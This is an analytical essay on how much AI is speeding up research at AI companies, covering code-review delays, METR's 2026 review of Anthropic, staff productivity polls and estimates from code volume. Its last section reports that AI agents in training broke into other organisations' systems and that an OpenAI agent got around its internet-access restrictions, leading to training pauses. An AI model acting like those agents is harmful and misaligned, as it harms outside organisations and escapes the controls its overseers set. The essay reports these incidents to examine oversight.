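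Careful review would therefore have limited how fast research could go if the company had kept its old standard. The company raised that limit by requiring less review, much like the managers in the earlier example who approved every tenth research cycle instead of every one.

Changes in waiting times are also consistent with friction growing as work speeds up. Before AI use took off, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received written comments took at least 63 hours from the first edit to the end of review. That figure rose to about 114 hours as volume grew, and was still around 73 hours in 2026, after the company had let much of the work skip human review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They may have been harder to judge for reasons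 other than size.

A developer can start a second change while the first is waiting, so output could double even if each change took longer. But an AI company deciding what to try in its next large training run may have no equally useful project to work on in the meantime.

The lighter checking did not cause an obvious fall in quality. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would not reflect undiscovered security flaws or code that will be hard to change in two years. If such problems are common, the company will lose some of the time it saved on review to repairs.

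### More code than finished software

A company can also write much more code without finishing many more products. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

Amdahl's law could explain this gap even if no friction grew. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release, and only coding became 2.8 times as fast, releases would come 1.3 times as fast. Even instant coding would make releases only about 1.6 times as fast. The other 64% would include testing, design and talking to customers as well as waiting for approval, and the two percentages don't show how much time each took. Developers may also have put more into each release, in which case the number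 of releases understates their gains.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR published its findings on 5 November, and the newsletter thezvi quotes them at length.

METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff surveys and counts of code. They also held about 15 interviews. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic refused a few of their requests for data.

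METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, METR thinks the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

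The estimate depends heavily on a few recent models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

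uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* translates into German METR's reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again very recently, and the index has sometimes risen less than the models' real-world effects.

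Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify.

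That is a reasonable motive, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. It was free to publish its overall conclusions, and one of them was unwelcome to Anthropic. In a separate review published the same day, METR examined a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that the public version of that report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

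### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae reports that METR puts AI's share at about 80%, with great uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause.

If Anthropic's research is going twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be going about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7. This is consistent with Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

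METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. It has little confidence in this result because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the analysis behind the result.

METR's result is little evidence that organisational friction will stay small, because those four possible bottlenecks don't include meetings, approvals or disagreements between teams. The doubling is better evidence, because people at Anthropic still direct the research. If their decisions limit its pace, that limit must be at least as high as the company's current pace. That would be about twice its pace before October 2025, and the limit could be much higher.

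### Twelve times as productive

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI had made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using a previous model had estimated about half that.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and question framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to explain what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

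There are at least six possible reasons for the gap between 12 and two.

- Staff may overestimate their gains. In a METR trial from 2025, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, experienced developers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, when it had actually added 19%. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce 12 to eight, so the staff would have to be much worse judges than those developers for this to be the whole explanation. The tools were also much weaker then.
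- The two figures have different starting points. Staff compared themselves with people who had no AI, while METR compared Anthropic with its own pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when staff were already using some AI. The index also measures test scores, and twice as much research need not raise scores twice as fast.
- Experiments need computing power, which staff cannot increase by working faster. Ten times as many ideas are of limited use if the company can afford to test only twice as many.
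- Each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Staff may also be using AI for extra work that they would never have bothered to do by hand, such as a better-looking chart.
- People have to check what AI produces. An engineer who receives 12 times as much code cannot read it 12 times as fast.
- Teams still have to coordinate. They have to agree on which results to trust, how to share the computers and what to put into the next model.

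Only the last two involve friction, and checking is friction only when the work waits for a person to do it. The published data cannot separate these two from the other four. METR's finding about training compute does not help much either, because it concerns what caused the acceleration, and a company can speed up for other reasons while a shortage of computing power stops it from speeding up more.

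The whole gap could be explained by AI speeding up only part of the work. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. However fast AI did that 55%, research could never go more than about 2.2 times as fast, so Anthropic would already be close to its limit. Progress at three times the old pace would mean that this explanation was wrong or that AI had begun to speed up the rest of the work. METR considers further acceleration a real possibility, but one year of data is too little to tell.

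Anthropic could settle much of this by recording when an agent finishes a task, when a person first looks at the result and when that person decides what to do next. The software company kept similar records, so He and colleagues could tell that reviewers had become slower. METR had access to Anthropic's counts of code and pull requests, but the material it could publish does not show how long people spent on them. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its pace, but he did not mention waiting times.

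### An estimate from the amount of code

In a July 2026 post that gives his own opinion and not METR's, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to avoid the problem of self-reports by starting from output. Anthropic had announced that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculated what this implied about research.

He assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

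output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, which gives 2.8.

That figure hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. Kwa attributes this to researchers moving their time to wherever it is most useful. If code is worth little without other work, they spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise must mean that AI has made coding extremely fast and freed many hours for the rest. If code can replace other work, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough for the same rise.

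The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set after asking people what they found reasonable. Output rises by a factor of 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7. After other adjustments, including one for AI being less helpful with the most important code, he settles on about 2.5. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines of code as a person to do the same job, as a small earlier sample suggested, the figure falls to around two.

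Kwa's calculation bears directly on friction. Suppose code were useless without a matching amount of discussion. Researchers who once split their time equally between coding and discussion could then at most double their discussion by giving up coding entirely, so useful code could at most double too. An eightfold increase is incompatible with that if the extra code is useful, but Kwa accepts that a lot of it may not be. His colleagues at METR generate code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks.

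When a company's researchers become 2.8 times as productive, its research speeds up by less than that, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, that research speed rises with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55. By this rule, the company's research would go about 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's figures four months later. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are so uncertain that it may be partly luck.

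Under the same rule, the staff's 12 becomes 3.9, or 3.1 if they also overestimated as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did. Computing power and inflated self-reports could therefore explain most of the gap, leaving a factor of less than two for the other four reasons. Organisational friction may be part of that remainder, but these figures are consistent with its effect being small.

### Work that Claude leads

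In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, but Claude does more than assist them.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model may overrate work done by a similar model, and a new version of the rater could rate the same work differently. An outside check on a sample of projects would help. METR's findings provide a partial check and suggest a more modest role for Claude. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR concluded that AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of training, though staff described signs that it might do so soon.

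Both accounts could be right, because a quarter of the work could include many small experiments and repairs but none of the decisions that shape the next model. Kwa quotes Anthropic's April assessment of an earlier model, which described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." Similarly, AI gave Procter & Gamble's employees better ideas but did not make them better at choosing among those ideas.

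Handing a quarter of the work to Claude may not have reduced the load on the people who direct the rest. If the total amount of research doubled, the 74% that Claude did not lead would be about 1.5 times as much work as people led before, and they also have to supervise Claude's share. If the total then stopped growing, the index would need to pass 50% before people led less work than they did originally.

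The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads could pass 50% in about February 2027 and reach 100% a year later, if it follows a straight line through the two published figures. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These projections assume that the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads. Companies probably delegate the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer to hand over than the first, though competitive pressure might make them delegate faster.

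The index also does not record how often work stops for human approval. Two companies could both report that AI leads 26% of their research, even if one has a person approve every step and the other has a person read only the final result. The first would spend far more time waiting for decisions. Counting the approvals in each project would measure friction better than the share of work that AI leads.

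### Pauses in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. This was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).
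- Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.
- In September OpenAI paused all other training and use of its most capable models that involved tools, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India describes this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved a model that it had planned to release in October.

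The companies' leaders chose these pauses because they thought going on would be dangerous. The time was not lost to ordinary friction, such as waiting for a busy manager or a divided committee, so the pauses reveal little about how slowly organisations decide. They are good evidence that people at these companies could still stop training when they wanted to, even after AI had taken over much of the work.

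Short pauses have little effect on the pace over a year. If a company working at twice its old pace stops everything for two weeks, it still averages about 1.92 times its old pace for the year. Anthropic paused much less of its work than that. According to The Indian Express, it finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, and METR still put its pace in October at about twice the old one. How fast it would have gone without the pause is unknown.

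The companies reacted to harm that had already happened. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. A week's delay in noticing a problem matters more as research speeds up, because more happens in that week. So the ability to stop training gives people less control than it appears to if they learn too late that they should use it.

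Choosing a pace and keeping to it is harder than stopping, because leaders would need to know how fast their research was going. METR's review suggests that the speed Anthropic reported publicly in August was too low. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. A company that learns only after a year of data that its rate of progress has doubled could not have deliberately kept the rate below that level.

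It would also need its competitors to slow down. On 12 September, during METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, did not. Anthropic's pace in October did not reflect the call, but a company can want everyone to slow down together and still be reluctant to do so alone.

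OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end, because the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. The delay would then depend partly on how long engineers took to build the safeguards and partly on how much evidence the company's leaders wanted. A competitor's next release could easily change how much evidence they wanted.
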